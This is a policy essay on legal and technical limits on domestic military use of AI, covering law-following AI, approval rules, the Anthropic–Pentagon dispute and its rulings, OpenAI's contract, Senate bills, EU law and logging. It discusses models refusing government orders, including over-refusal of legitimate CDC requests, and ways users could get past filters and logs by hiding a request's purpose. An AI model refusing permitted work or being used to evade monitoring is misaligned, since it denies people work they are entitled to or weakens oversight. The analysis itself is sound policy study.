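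The engineers who maintain new AI systems and the companies that set limits on their use could also refuse. But a contractor in another state is less likely than a soldier at the scene to know what is happening, and has not sworn a military oath to uphold the Constitution.

### Law-following AI

If software takes over work that people might have refused to do, one answer is to build software that can refuse. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed a proposal called law-following AI, which holds that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, should reject illegal instructions from anyone. An agent would serve the official using it, but only within the law, much as a government employee should. Older proposals involved translating individual laws into code. The idea is more practical with language models, which can read a statute in ordinary English and apply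 it to a request.

It is still unclear which laws the system should follow. O'Keefe and colleagues would begin with core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The Posse Comitatus Act is a criminal statute, so it would probably qualify. The Pentagon's 1980 directive on collecting information about civilians is only an internal rule, so a system that ignored it could build a file on peaceful protesters without breaking any criminal law. But a system told to follow every regulation would refuse many orders over trivial breaches. Forethought lists the choice of laws among the proposal's open questions and suggests a narrower minimum requirement that government AI not help undermine the constitutional order.

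Someone also has to decide what the law means. If the system follows the government's lawyers, it offers little protection when those lawyers are wrong. A February 2025 executive order makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on executive branch employees. If the same rule applied to software, a "law-following" system would follow the president's view of the law. The system could instead predict what a court would decide, but then it could refuse an order that the Justice Department had approved, even though no judge had ruled on it.

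The Los Angeles deployment shows how hard it would be for an AI system to decide which orders to refuse. If a system had accepted Hegseth's memo about a constitutional exception, it would have helped troops do what Breyer later found illegal. Breyer's ruling would have supported rejecting the memo, but the government's appeal was still to come. Forethought raises the same problem for a constitutional crisis in which authorities disagree about what is legal, and does not claim to have solved it.

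A sensible compromise would be for the system to refuse to break a court order that applies to the unit or to commit an obvious crime. If the law was disputed, it would stop and send the question to a person outside the unit that made the request. These rules would roughly match a soldier's duty and add a requirement to ask for advice. They would not have prevented everything that happened in Los Angeles, but someone other than the commander would have had to approve the crowd control in writing.

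Lies are harder to deal with because a model gets most of its information from its users. A user could say that a judge has signed a warrant or that a peaceful march is an armed attack. Yoon falsified his proclamation after the event, and a better-prepared leader could have false paperwork ready beforehand. Forethought also warns that military leaders could use AI to write justifications good enough to persuade other AI systems. Courts could prevent some of this by signing orders electronically, so that the system could check the signature itself. But a signature cannot prove what is happening in a street, which a soldier there could see for himself.

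### Would a refusing machine be safe?

The main military objection to AI systems that can refuse orders is that soldiers have to be able to rely on their equipment. A system that wrongly refuses during a missile attack or a flood could get people killed. Designers can reduce this risk by limiting refusals to particular uses, such as identifying people inside the country or moving armed units towards a crowd, where a short delay usually does less harm.

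Soldiers given the same orders may respond differently. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some soldiers broke windows to enter the National Assembly while others waited on the far side of a bridge. If every unit used the same AI model, they would all get the same answer, so one mistake could stop an entire lawful operation or let an entire unlawful one proceed. Using models from several companies would help a little, but an official whose order was refused by one model could try another.

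Law-following AI also gives power to whoever trains it. A company that decides how a model interprets the Insurrection Act has some control over what an elected president can do with it. No voter chose the company, and a later update could change the interpretation without anyone outside the company noticing. Companies make such choices whenever they train a model, since a model that obeys every order also reflects a decision. That is a reason for Congress to set the rules for military models publicly rather than leave them to the companies. Outside testers could then check whether a model follows the published rules, though they would also need to look for hidden loyalties.

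For now, the proposal is strongest where the law is clearest. Designers can define and test a model's refusal to compile lists of people because of their politics, but no one should leave a model to decide whether a president has validly found that a rebellion exists.

### Rules that need more than one person

A simpler safeguard is to require several people to approve an action before the system carries it out. Forethought suggests such rules for autonomous weapons, along with a cap on how much autonomous force one person can command and limits on where the weapons can operate. The approval rules could apply equally well to a search for named protesters.

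How much protection a second person provides depends on what that person has to check, and on who can dismiss them.

| Rule | Who takes part | What the other person or body does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear missile launch | Two officers at the launch site | Confirms that the order is genuine | Does not review the president's decision |
| South Korean martial law | The president and the cabinet | Discusses the declaration beforehand | The president can simply inform ministers |
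| UK warrants for intrusive surveillance | A minister and a senior judge | Reviews whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate | The judge normally hears only the government's side |
| US militia law of 1792 | The president and a federal judge | Certifies that ordinary law enforcement has failed | Congress dropped the requirement in 1795 |

The most famous two-person rule, the one for nuclear launches, is a poor model for domestic operations. It stops one officer from launching a missile without authority, but both officers are supposed to obey a genuine order from the president.

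Yoon's case shows how a leader can reduce consultation to a formality. He called 11 cabinet members to his office, and several testified that he told them what he had already decided. He failed to call nine others or told them too late. The meeting did not stop him, but the courts later convicted him of violating the ministers' right to deliberate. Requiring approval would have been a stronger check than a right to discuss, and software could enforce it by not running until each person had signed.

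A second signature from the same chain of command would add little protection. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, and so did his deputy, but the next official in line fired Cox. The resignations badly damaged Nixon politically because they were public. A president who needed a second signature on a list of protesters could likewise ask one officer after another until someone signed, and if the work was secret, nobody outside would know how many had refused.

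A judge is a better choice for that signature because the president cannot fire judges. In the hypothetical case, there was time before Saturday to get a court's approval for the search. Emergencies would need an exception that let two officers act immediately but required a judge's approval within a day or two. Without that deadline, officials could avoid the judge by calling every search urgent.

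## Can AI companies restrict domestic military use by contract?

A company that sells an AI model to the armed forces can propose limits on its use, but it can't make the government accept them. The Department of Defense can buy from a competitor instead. In 2026, the department labelled Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a security risk after the company insisted on two limits. The dispute led to two court rulings with opposite results, and neither gives a supplier the right to keep its terms.

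### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms for a government version, Claude Gov, were looser than the public ones and allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The Department of Defense accepted these limits for about two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. The department granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

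That autumn the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing the government "all lawful use" of Claude. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to include such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had different reasons for keeping the two restrictions. It thought Claude was too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary. On surveillance, the company argued that AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

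On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Amodei, had written the memo that justified the designation. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close"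 on a new contract.

### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress requires challenges under the newer law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Who ruled | Judge Lin, San Francisco | The D.C. Circuit, by two votes to one |
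| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had publicly accused it of "arrogance". The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had quietly refused the clause. Lin didn't believe this, because the department had worked under the same restrictions for two years without calling them a risk.

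Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which concerns adversaries who sabotage or secretly subvert a system. Arguing openly about a contract is neither sabotage nor secret subversion. The government had also given Anthropic no chance to respond before acting, and it conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order to military contractors. But Lin accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, so her ruling protects Anthropic's right to criticise the government but does not protect the company's contract terms.

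The D.C. Circuit was interpreting a broader definition, the one in the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), reads the act as covering the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do its job. The supplier's motives are irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

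Anthropic argued that it had no "kill switch" for models already in use. The majority answered that the department would need new versions, which Anthropic would also shape. On free speech, the majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" in the 2018 act should cover only deliberate, deceptive subversion, because the act lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". She warned that the next supplier would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

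The two rulings are compatible as readings of different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. They are much harder to reconcile on motive, because both designations arose from the same dispute in the same week.

Henderson's warning is persuasive because the majority's definition could fit almost any AI supplier. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In Lin's court, however, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other such model. If every supplier can shape its next model, the government can use the label to pressure any of them to sign its contracts.

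On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Yet Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April.

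### What OpenAI and others accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons among OpenAI's "red lines". Tech Policy Press found it perplexing that the department had accepted limits that seemed identical to those it had rejected from Anthropic.

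OpenAI agreed to allow its system to be used for "all lawful purposes" and tied most of its limits to existing law, whereas Anthropic wanted to prohibit some uses even if they were legal. OpenAI's original surveillance clause stated that the system "shall not be used for unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information", with the qualification "as consistent with these authorities". The clause could still have allowed a lot of monitoring. Any internal rule might count as a constraint, and the department's intelligence manual classifies data that anyone can buy as publicly available, so officials might not consider it private.

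After widespread criticism, OpenAI published stronger wording on 2 March. Under the new clause, the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. According to a second clause, the department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including with commercially acquired personal data.

This is an improvement because, in the hypothetical march, a unit that used the model to identify marchers from a data broker's phone records would appear to break the contract, even if it bought the records legally. But the first new clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws", and a government lawyer could argue that it prohibits only surveillance that is already illegal. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could also exempt information about Americans that analysts pick up while looking for someone else.

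OpenAI adds the department "affirmed" that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use its services without a new agreement, but the clauses OpenAI published do not include that promise. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's messaging that week had "only raised more questions". As of 3 March, the two sides had still not formally signed the revised agreement, according to Axios's sources, cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

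Another clause prohibits "domestic law-enforcement activities except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act" and other law. It gives OpenAI a reason to end the contract if soldiers use its model for illegal policing, but it doesn't prohibit anything the law allows. If a president invoked the Insurrection Act, troops could legally do police work, and the clause would no longer stop them from using the model for it.

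Less is public about other suppliers. Press reports in early 2026 said that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, and that Google had later agreed to let its AI be used for any lawful government purpose. Google's contract reportedly states that its AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. A statement of intended use is weaker than a ban, and a single analyst might satisfy the condition of human oversight.

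### Does "lawful" mean lawful now or lawful at signing?

An "all lawful use" clause ordinarily means that the government may use the model in any way the law allows at the time of use. If the law is later loosened, the contract permits more uses too. The parties can avoid this by stating in the contract that the rules in force on a particular date will keep applying to them.

OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to current surveillance and weapons laws and policies even if they later change, because it refers to them "as they exist today". The published text supports that claim better for weapons than for surveillance. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons dated 25 January 2023. The surveillance clauses cite statutes by the year Congress passed them, such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Congress has amended that act many times, and nobody would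 read the contract as restoring the 1978 version. The same clauses refer to "applicable" department directives, which most naturally means those in force at the time. The published clauses leave the question open, though an unpublished part of the contract may settle it.

The date at which the contract fixes the rules matters most for rules that the executive branch can change by itself. Without asking Congress, the defence secretary could cancel the 1980 directive that restricts files on civilians. If the contract fixed the rules at signing, the department would still have to follow the old directive when using OpenAI's models. Otherwise the contract would lose that protection the day the directive was cancelled. Fixing the date could not weaken later protections, since the government must obey new laws whatever its contracts allow.

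Government lawyers interpret the law first, whatever the date. If a supplier had objected to its AI being used for crowd control in Los Angeles, officials could have cited Hegseth's "constitutional exception", and the supplier would have had to stop work or challenge that claim in court.

### What a company can see and stop

A contract does little to restrict a customer if the supplier never learns that the customer has broken it. Anthropic gives Claude Gov to the department or a contractor, which then runs it. Anthropic can no longer change the model, switch it off or see what users ask. The system gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the scoring tool cannot block anything. Lin therefore described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit".

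Anthropic depends on others to tell it how the military uses Claude. After the American operation to capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role. Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection, and Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, but Michael cited the question as a reason to distrust the company. Suppliers will struggle to enforce a surveillance ban if they cannot observe violations and the government treats their questions as hostile.

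OpenAI has kept more technical control. Its models run only in the cloud, behind filters that it operates and updates, and employees with security clearances work alongside the government. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

That should catch some violations that Anthropic would miss, but the filter checks only the request, which may not reveal its purpose. An analyst could ask the model to match a list of phone locations with a list of addresses without mentioning that the phones came from a protest. Employees who noticed a possible violation could not simply tell the public, because revealing classified information can be a crime. OpenAI's stated remedy is to end the contract, which would not erase a list the model had already made. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told TechRadar that layers of opacity will severely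 hinder efforts to understand the effects of military AI in war. The same secrecy would make a broken promise about domestic use hard to discover.

### Rules trained into the model

Companies can also train a model to refuse certain requests. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. In its description, which it calls a constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and compares such a refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. A refusal learned in training stays with the model wherever it runs, including on a classified network that the company cannot monitor.

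Training a model to refuse improper requests has its own weaknesses. Anthropic says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution, so outsiders cannot assume that Claude Gov follows all of it. Training is also imprecise. In 2025 the public version of Claude refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A model that would refuse to spy on protesters may also still help if the user hides the fact that the targets are protesters.

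The D.C. Circuit's ruling adds a legal risk, because the majority treated restrictions trained into Claude as part of the reason for excluding it. The government told Lin it feared Anthropic might "surreptitiously" change a future model to reflect its own moral views. Published rules can reduce that fear, because the department can check a model's behaviour against them before using it. The department already tests each new version of Claude and decides when to deploy it, and Lin found no evidence that those tests were inadequate. The government might accept law-following AI, which would still obey lawful orders, more readily than a company's own list of prohibited uses.

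### Who should set the limits?

The government mainly argues that a supplier should not hold a veto over lawful military operations. Voters cannot remove a chief executive as they can a president. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. If that is accurate, the arrangement would be absurd during a missile attack, although Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

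A model might also fail when soldiers depend on it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court majority in Washington worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". This argument is strong for combat but weaker for domestic surveillance. If a model refuses to sort marchers by their politics, the analyst can ask a lawyer or use another tool, and the delay is unlikely to kill anyone.

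Anthropic's argument that the law has fallen behind is strongest on purchased data, where the need for a warrant is still unsettled. But a company that wants to restrict legal activities has to define them clearly. Benjamin Wittes, the editor of Lawfare, supports Anthropic's lawsuit but points out that "mass surveillance" is not a defined term in American surveillance law. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, gives the example of cameras outside the Pentagon that legally surveil a great many people by comparing every visitor's face with pictures of known terrorists.

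Wittes would limit the ban to secretly acquiring bulk data on Americans, and would let Claude analyse data that the government already has. His definition is clearer than Anthropic's, but his ban would not cover the work for which a language model is most useful, such as finding out whose phones appear in a set of records. A unit rarely needs Claude to buy the records. OpenAI's amended clause is better on this point because it covers both buying data and using the purchased data.

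A third view is that neither the Pentagon nor the companies should decide. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, welcomed his company's amended contract but said that people's safety should not depend on "trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies". The obvious alternative is for legislatures to decide, since they can make rules in public for every supplier, while a contract binds only its parties. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from", so if one company refuses, another may do the work. Wittes also notes that no contract with the military would prevent immigration agents from using Claude to find people.

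If limits on domestic military use are left to Congress, it may do nothing. It has still not banned government purchases of personal data, and the bills that followed the Anthropic dispute face the same obstacles. Until a law passes, a contract may be the only limit on some legal but dangerous uses, so companies do better to negotiate one than to wait. Congress could make negotiating safer for them with a small amendment to the 2018 act, stating that a restriction a supplier openly discloses does not count as manipulation. The Pentagon could still reject the terms and buy elsewhere, but it could no longer label the company a security risk for proposing them.

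## Do any laws on AI cover the military at home?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law that specifically limits how the armed forces may use AI on people in the United States. Older rules, including the Posse Comitatus Act and the limits on military data, still apply when soldiers use software, but they were not written for AI models that can sort people in a crowd. Senators introduced several bills in 2026 that would add limits specific to military AI use at home. Europe has a broad AI law and a treaty on AI, but both largely leave out the military.

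### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The best-known American rule on military AI is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Some defensive weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that intercept incoming missiles. The phrase "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

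The directive applies to weapons wherever the military uses them and has no separate rules for use inside the United States. A robot that chose which rioters to hit with rubber bullets would need the same senior approval as one built for a battlefield. But the directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover a camera drone over a march, software that forecasts violence, or software that ranks marchers.

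The defence secretary can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. A 2023 law requires the secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days of a change, but it does not let them block it.

### Four bills and one crowd

Four of the 2026 bills, all from Democratic senators, would limit the department's use of AI on people in the United States. Their sponsors describe them in similar terms, but the bills' wording differs a lot. Suppose an Army unit with no particular suspect runs every face in a video of a peaceful march through recognition software to find out who took part.

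Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in March. The bill would ban the department from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people inside the country without an "individualized, articulable legal basis", wherever the data came from. The scan would be illegal under the bill whether soldiers filmed the march themselves or bought the video, because the unit has no individual legal basis for scanning each person.

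Slotkin's bill does not, however, require a warrant or define a legal basis. If a soldier reported that a man in a red jacket had thrown a bottle, the unit would have an individual reason to look for him. Facial recognition software might still compare every face in the crowd to find him, and the bill has no rule about the other faces. The bill also bans using AI "solely" to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects, which could allow monitoring that has a second purpose. The defence secretary could waive the bill's limits on weapons but not those on surveillance. *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026) describes the bill as a ban on "domestic mass surveillance". The bill does not use that phrase, which is an advantage because the phrase is vague.

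Kirsten Gillibrand of New York followed in June with the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, the most detailed of the four on surveillance. Among other things, it bars the department from using AI to identify a US person in the United States "across datasets", map their movements or contacts, give them a threat score, or keep a watchlist or dossier on them. Matching the faces in the video with names in another database would clearly break this rule. The ban covers querying and analysing information as well as collecting it, so the unit could not defend the scan by saying it already held the data.

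The bill has two important gaps. First, it protects only US persons, mainly citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student at a protest against immigration raids would have no protection. The unit also can't tell who is a US person until it has identified people. Second, the bill makes an exception for identifying "a specific, credible, and articulable threat" to the department's personnel or operations. Since the administration described its Los Angeles mission as protection, a commander could cite this exception for almost any crowd near soldiers. A court should reject that argument if the unit scans everyone, because a threat the unit is still looking for is not yet specific.

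The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, written by Adam Schiff of California, is mainly about weapons but contains some of the broadest limits on data. It would bar using AI "with the intent, purpose, or outcome" of inferring the past, present or future location of anyone in the United States, unless a court order for that individual or another legal requirement allowed it. Putting a name to a face in the video reveals where that person was on the day of the march, so the unit would normally need an order for each marcher. The outcome alone would break the rule, even if the unit had only meant to study the size of the crowd. The bill would also prohibit inferring anyone's political identity or immigration status, even with a warrant.

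Schiff's limits would also apply to other federal agencies that received the department's systems or analysis, and to military staff in joint task forces. They would not bind city police. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, notes that several of these restrictions are already department policy, but a statute would stop a defence secretary from withdrawing them.

Section 10 of the HALO Act could undo much of this. It lifts the bans for unarmed platforms and for "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". These exceptions closely resemble those in Directive 3000.09, where they make sense because the directive is about weapons. In Schiff's bill, they would exempt a camera drone from the surveillance rules, and perhaps the face recognition software too. A judge might reject that reading, because the bill expressly applies the bans to intelligence analysis.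 Schiff could remove the doubt by deleting one section number from Section 10.

Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* on the same day as Schiff's bill. The press release *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) links the bill to the department's treatment of AI companies that insisted on safeguards. The bill's ban on domestic monitoring starts out stricter than Slotkin's, requiring "a warrant obtained based on probable cause of a crime". If the sentence stopped there, the scan would clearly be illegal.

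But the sentence ends with "except for activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". Government lawyers could argue that nobody needs a warrant to look at video of a public street, so the scan is lawful and the ban does not apply. On that reading, the bill would prohibit only what other laws already prohibit, much like an "all lawful use" clause in a contract. A court might instead limit the exception to surveillance that a statute specifically authorises, because otherwise the warrant requirement would have no effect. The sponsors' summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), describes a ban on "warrantless monitoring" and leaves out the exception.

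| Bill | Whom it protects | What the unit would need before the scan | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Anyone in the United States | A legal basis for each person | Name one suspect and scan everyone to find him |
| Gillibrand | US persons in the United States | An exception, such as a specific threat to troops | Claim that the crowd threatens soldiers |
| Schiff | Anyone in the United States | Usually a court order for each person | Argue that the software is not a weapon system |
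| Coons–Reed | Anyone reasonably believed to be in the United States | A warrant | Argue that the scan is already lawful |

Gillibrand's list would work best if it protected everyone in the country, as Slotkin's bill does. None of the four bills would let people sue if the Department of Defense broke the rules. All four also focus on that department, so immigration agents or city police could still scan the video if they obtained it themselves. González, a critic, told Responsible Statecraft that it was "misleading" to suggest the legislation would "prohibit" the military's use of AI.

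### What went into the defence bill

Gillibrand had no cosponsors when she announced her bill, and planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). Congress passes this defence bill every year, so lawmakers often attach proposals that would struggle to pass alone.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 act on 10 June. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft's rules on AI largely follow the Coons–Reed bill, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the text. The draft would turn the directive's reviews into law, require records of how a weapon selects its targets, and create a central register of failures and near misses. But the committee also encouraged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and largely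 endorsed autonomous weapons.

The Arms Control Association calls the draft's protections against domestic surveillance "less specific" than those in the other Democratic proposals. Gillibrand and Schiff list particular kinds of analysis that the military may not do, such as assigning threat scores or inferring someone's location, while the Coons and Reed bill, which the draft came from, puts its protections into one sentence with an open-ended exception. The vaguer wording may have been easier for Republicans to accept, but it leaves the department's lawyers more to interpret.

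The House passed its own version of the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, with a separate bill on voter eligibility attached, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In June, Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* described the House version as requiring the department's policies on AI and autonomous weapons to be updated. Such a requirement could let the department decide most of the content.

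In the Senate, a vote to move towards debate on the committee's draft failed on 14 July, with 50 votes to 46 when supporters needed 60. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the committee's draft, not with a version passed by the full Senate.

The act had still not become law in early December, when Congress was considering adding stricter controls on chip exports, as The Washington Sun reported. Such a delay is fairly normal, since defence authorization acts since the late 1970s have become law on average 45 days after the financial year begins on 1 October. Negotiators from the two chambers could strengthen or remove the surveillance limits when they work out a joint text. If the act does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the next Congress will have to start again.

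### What European AI law leaves out

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI across the economy and government. Article 2(3) excludes systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on who operates it. The Act could therefore cover soldiers who use AI to help solve ordinary crimes and exempt police who use it only for national security.

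The Act would apply to a military system lent to the police for ordinary police work. Under its preamble, the Act covers any excluded system used for law enforcement or public security, even temporarily, and the user must make sure that the system complies. Courts use a preamble to interpret a law, but it does not itself create duties. This passage only explains the word "exclusively" in Article 2(3), so judges would probably follow it. American law is weaker here, because the Posse Comitatus Act generally does not apply once the military has lent the equipment to police.

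The Act would also limit what European police could do with the borrowed software. Since February 2025, it has banned most live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as preventing a terrorist attack. For recorded video, police may not use face recognition in an "untargeted way" with no link to a crime, a real threat of one or a missing person, so they could not scan footage of a peaceful march just to see who came. The rule on recordings was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone that part of the Act until December 2027.

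The EU's highest court has made it difficult for a government to keep the software outside the Act by calling unrest a threat to national security. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case on phone records, the court distinguished threats to national security, such as terrorism, from the general risk of disturbances, even serious ones. Under that distinction, a riot over immigration policy would not normally count as a threat to national security, though the case was not about AI.

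The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 countries, opened its own treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. The treaty excludes "matters relating to national defence". Countries also do not have to apply it when they use AI to protect their national security interests, although they must still follow international human rights law. The treaty does cover ordinary police work, so an army would have a stronger case than a police force for claiming that a scan falls outside its rules. The United States signed the treaty in 2024 but has not ratified it, so is not bound by it.

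### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat.

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention applies to armed conflict and excludes internal disturbances such as "riots, isolated and sporadic acts of violence". New rules would therefore not cover a protest unless governments gave them a wider scope, which the convention allows. Governments have a practical reason to do so, because a weapon that can select human targets on a battlefield could do the same in a city. But many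 would probably resist international rules on how they police their own people, and the United States and Russia already oppose a binding agreement.

Even a wider scope would leave out most of the AI that armies use at home, because the negotiations are about weapons, which don't include software that scans a march or ranks neighbourhoods.

### Logs, reports and audits

A ban on scanning crowds is hard to enforce if nobody outside the unit knows about the scan. Keeping a log is the most basic remedy. Gillibrand's bill would require a log of every high-risk use of AI, including any domestic analysis of individuals that the bill's exceptions allow.

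Secrecy is a weak objection to keeping a log, because the log can stay on the same classified network as the system. Storage is also cheap. If 1,000 analysts each sent a model 100 prompts a day, and each prompt with its answer took up 10 kilobytes, the log would grow by about one gigabyte a day.

Checking the log takes much more work. At five minutes per prompt, reviewing all 100,000 would take more than 1,000 people working full-time, while reviewing a random 1 percent would take about ten. That sample would probably miss a single improper search, but a project that needed 300 prompts would have about a 95 percent chance of appearing in it. Because one prompt to a language model can search a whole crowd, the system should also flag any prompt that returns information on many people, whether or not it is in the sample.

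Logs create a privacy problem because they record whom the military looked for and what it found. Ordinary units must normally destroy such information within 90 days, but a marcher arrested because of a list might not learn of the list for a year. The unit could delete its copy on time and leave a sealed one with a court.

Someone outside the department also has to receive the information. Gillibrand's bill would require the defence secretary to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first use of each category of high-risk AI or, in extraordinary circumstances, within 48 hours after it. Lawmakers would learn that the military had started analysing individuals at home, but not that it had analysed a particular march. Schiff's bill would require two reports a year, and the Coons–Reed bill would require one a year until 2037. Such reports could help Congress improve the rules,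 but they would arrive too late to affect a deployment that lasts two weeks.

During civil unrest, an automatic report would be more useful. Whenever a unit used AI to analyse identifiable people, the system could send the log to a judge within a day or two. A judge can order the unit to stop, which a committee cannot do. Committee members can change the law, but the president's party may control the committee, and secrecy rules often prevent members from speaking publicly. Sending the log to both would take little more work than sending it to one.

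The government could at least publish the number of people the military has analysed, which would reveal little about the military's methods. The FBI's searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans fell sharply while the government published yearly totals, but the bureau also tightened its internal rules, so publication may not explain the whole drop.

Auditors can find problems that don't show up in a log, such as software that wrongly flags peaceful people far more often than its supplier promised. They need access to the system and enough technical staff to test it. The Senate committee's draft gives much of the testing of military AI to an office inside the Pentagon, but the department proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds this year, according to the Arms Control Association. Congress could pay for outside checks by its own auditor, the Government Accountability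 Office, whose staff already handle classified material.

An analyst can also do the work outside the system, on a private account or another agency's computer, and leave nothing in the log. Discovering this usually depends on a colleague reporting it. Federal law already protects service members who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. Schiff's bill would require clear reporting procedures for everyone who develops or uses military AI, including anonymous complaints "when appropriate". That would partly reverse Hegseth's decision to end anonymous complaints.

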